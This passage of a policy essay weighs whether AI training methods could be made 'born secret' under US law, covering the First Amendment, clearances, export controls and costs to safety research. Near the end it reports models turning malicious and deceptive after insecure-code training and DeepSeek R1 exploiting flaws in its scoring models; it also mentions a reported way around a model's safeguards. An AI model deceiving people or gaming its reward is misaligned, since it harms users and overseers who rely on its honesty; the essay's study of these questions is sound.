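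The law would also have to deal with combinations of public facts. In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that harmless facts can become secret when combined. Much AI research combines known techniques, so a law that adopted this theory could cover a great deal of ordinary work.

### The First Amendment test

Mark and Scher consider the First Amendment the largest obstacle to classifying AI research. Labelling a method secret does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified, but the newspapers were restrained only after the government asked the courts to stop them. If the government asked a judge to stop a researcher from publishing a training method, Mark and Scher expect the judge to treat the request as a classic prior restraint.

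The government would have to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher think this would require hard evidence. The destructive power of nuclear weapons was well known in 1979, but when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, they saw no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power. No clear precedent shows whether a speculative danger is enough, even a danger to human survival.

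A training method is also a poor fit for the word "immediate", because a reader would have to collect data and train a model before doing any harm. A working attack on encryption in current use would come much closer to meeting the test.

Mark and Scher believe the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. They think it likely protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein (2024) draws a similar distinction between source code and weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. EFF, a digital-rights group that backed Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules, opposes export controls on AI models, arguing that code is speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software is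 speech.

If Mark and Scher are right, the government would find it legally easier to control weights than ideas, and weights are also easier to guard.

They also think the government would have a better chance in court if it licensed the release of models. Licensing can be constitutional if it has clear standards, quick decisions and review by a judge, and if the government must justify each refusal. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation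 Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) is less hopeful and finds that recent rulings leave little room to regulate open-weight models.

### Clearances for a private, international workforce

Most nuclear weapon designers worked for the government or its contractors and accepted clearances as a condition of the job. AI companies hire from all over the world, and their staff change employers often. A law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would require a background investigation for everyone who needed to know a secret method. OpenAI's reasoning team alone grew to more than 300 people.

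Foreign staff would be a particular difficulty, as under the NSA's proposals. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks that if the government barred foreign employees from handling model weights, it could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry officials, and over time would make foreign talent very hard to recruit.

A milder version could follow the Atomic Energy Commission's "no-fund contracts", which bound companies without paying them. A few AI companies could make similar agreements with the government and apply them to staff through employment contracts. This would avoid much of the constitutional problem, but the agreements would not bind a university or start-up that found the same method independently.

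### Reviews fast enough for the field

An agency usually needs many months to issue a major rule. Mark and Scher list up to 90 days for the White House to review a draft, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 days for a second White House review. Together these can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. For a complex rule, the comment period alone can last 180 days, which is longer than the 130 days DeepSeek took to match o1.

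If the agency also wants to collect standard information from ten or more companies, it needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that this approval takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 because their total leaves out the final 60-day review.

Congress could remove most of these delays. Rules about military or foreign affairs are already exempt from public comment, and agencies can skip it in an emergency. Mark and Scher want Congress to add more exemptions.

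Faster rule-making would not speed up decisions about individual papers. A born-secret law restricts information automatically, so more of it stays secret when officials are slow. That may be tolerable for bomb designs, but American AI researchers would have to wait for permission to discuss their work while foreign competitors kept working.

The June 2026 executive order shows that even a short review worries the industry. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that a leaked draft would have given the government access to new models up to 90 days before release, but the final version reduced this to 30. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* says the change is probably good because 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle.

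### Foreign and open-weight developers

American law can punish people in the United States and restrict what they send abroad, but it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own research. A born-secret law would therefore need an agreement with other governments, at least those whose companies are close behind. In 1946 Congress barred the exchange of Restricted Data with other nations until there were enforceable international safeguards against nuclear weapons, and AI has no comparable agreement.

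Classifying training methods would not necessarily stop an American company from publishing a model's weights, because weights do not reveal how the model was trained. Competitors could then distill the model or build on it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can still work, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

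### Detection and penalties

A government can inspect a few large data centres more easily than it can learn what thousands of researchers are thinking. Someone who works out a secret method independently leaves no evidence of theft. Mark and Scher write that enforcing born secrecy for AI research would depend on continued work by the intelligence agencies.

Prosecuting a leak can spread the secret further, because a public trial may require the government to declassify evidence or confirm that the leak was accurate. Officials therefore often use administrative penalties instead. Mark and Scher also find that prosecutors tend to prefer the Espionage Act to the Atomic Energy Act. In 2008, for example, prosecutors charged Ben-Ami Kadish with spying for Israel after he shared about 150 documents, including restricted nuclear data.

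Penalties also tend to come too late. In early 2023, classified assessments of the war in Ukraine circulated in chat rooms on Discord, an online messaging service. The documents had already spread by the time the FBI arrested the leaker, Jack Teixeira, who later pleaded guilty. A short description of a training method would spread at least as easily.

### The reasoning method of 2024

OpenAI's reasoning method makes a good test case because so much of its history is public. Suppose that Congress had passed a born-secret law for AI before November 2023, when Reuters first reported on Q*, and that the courts had upheld it.

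| Requirement | What would have happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authority from Congress | No such law existed | Assumed |
| Definition | A definition by topic would have covered the method from the start, one by capability only after it worked, and one set at 10²⁶ operations probably never | Held only by topic |
| Public information | STaR had been public since 2022, and DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024 | Failed for the ingredients |
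| Clearances | OpenAI could have limited the method to cleared staff, at a cost in people and time | Probably held |
| Review | Officials could have cut the technical details from OpenAI's announcement | Might have held |
| Foreign developers | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were all in China | Failed |
| Detection and penalties | Outsiders guessed at the method in public, and prosecuting the right guess would have confirmed it | Failed |

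Clearances would have held but gained little, because there is no public evidence that OpenAI's staff gave the method to DeepSeek.

Review before publication had the best chance of causing a delay. Officials could have removed the sentence about large-scale reinforcement learning and the chart that gave competitors a reason to keep training. But customers would still have seen that o1 reasoned at length before answering and was much better at mathematics than earlier models. The government could have hidden that only by stopping OpenAI from selling o1.

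It is hard to say how much time this would have gained. No competitor released a comparable model during the ten months of rumours about Q*, so keeping o1 off the market might have gained months more. But Moonshot and DeepSeek released similar methods on the same day, which suggests that several groups were close.

The law would have done the most harm after 20 January 2025. DeepSeek's paper was available worldwide, but under the Atomic Energy Act's logic the method would have remained secret in the United States. Nathan Lambert explained the method to his readers on 21 January. Under the law, he might have needed permission, while researchers in China could discuss it freely.

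### Powers that companies and the government already use

Company secrecy is the most common alternative to classification. Employees sign confidentiality agreements. Employers can sue people who steal trade secrets, and the government can prosecute them, as it did Linwei Ding. But the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 expressly allows reverse engineering and independent discovery. A born-secret law would restrict teams that rediscover a method independently as well as people who steal it.

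Export controls can take effect much faster. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

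The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

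The legal basis for Commerce's letter was uncertain. It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs an export licence. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it. But customers who query Fable never see its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat access as a release of the technology.

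Commerce could reply that customers can distill a model from its answers. The Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can recover source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule exempts object code anyway. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order had worked within hours because Anthropic could switch off models running on its own systems, but no one can switch off a method people already know. The order also did not restrict competitors. The day after the letter, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised it as available across borders, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law.

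In principle, Commerce could use a similar letter to stop a company from sharing an unpublished training method with foreigners. This would be the closest thing to classification under current law, but it would not stop the company from sharing the method with Americans or stop another team from discovering it.

The third power is the federal testing framework that the June order called for. Companies can give the government access to certain new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The tests are classified, and so are the thresholds that determine which models they cover. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

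Participation in the framework is formally voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The framework covers models nearly ready for release, not the methods behind them, so it gives the government no control over a researcher's paper.

The secret US framework for evaluating AI does show how hard secret rules are to scrutinise. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the records and received 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that such secrecy invites corruption and "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models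 the framework covered or who had access to it.

### The value of delay and the cost to safety research

Supporters of classification need it to work only for a limited time. If a new method led to a model that could design a biological weapon or break widely used encryption, a few months of secrecy might be enough to test defences, repair software or negotiate with other governments. Mark and Scher argue that governments usually regulate a technology after a disaster, and that with a sufficiently capable AI this may be too late.

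The argument is strongest for information that products don't reveal, such as failed experiments, data preparation and the exact settings of large training runs. Criminal penalties might also do more than a confidentiality agreement to discourage staff from discussing these things at parties or with a new employer.

The leading companies already withhold most of this information, so classification would add only the delay beyond what company secrecy achieves. Nobody has measured that extra delay. The law would mainly change the behaviour of those who now publish, such as university researchers, non-profit laboratories and smaller companies.

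Many of those people study how AI goes wrong. Mark and Scher cite an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models sometimes became malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. Anyone who fine-tunes models needs to know this, but because it is a finding about training methods, a broad definition by topic would make it secret.

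Outsiders can check a company's safety claims only if they know something about its training. Redwood Research could review OpenAI's mistake in scoring its models' reasoning because OpenAI had disclosed it. Under a born-secret law, OpenAI might have needed permission to do so. If it hadn't received permission, other companies could have repeated the mistake without knowing anyone had made it before.

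Congress could exempt safety research, but the same result often helps with both safety and performance. DeepSeek reported that R1 learned to exploit flaws in the models that scored its answers when it trained with them for too long. Safety researchers can learn from this one way training can fail, and competitors can learn when to stop using such models in training. An official would have to decide which use mattered more before anyone could publish the result.

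The government could instead give selected outside researchers clearances to study the methods in secret. They might find serious problems, but other scientists could not check their work. Livermore's reviewers judged the Nth Country design in secret, and the public still doesn't know what yield they calculated.
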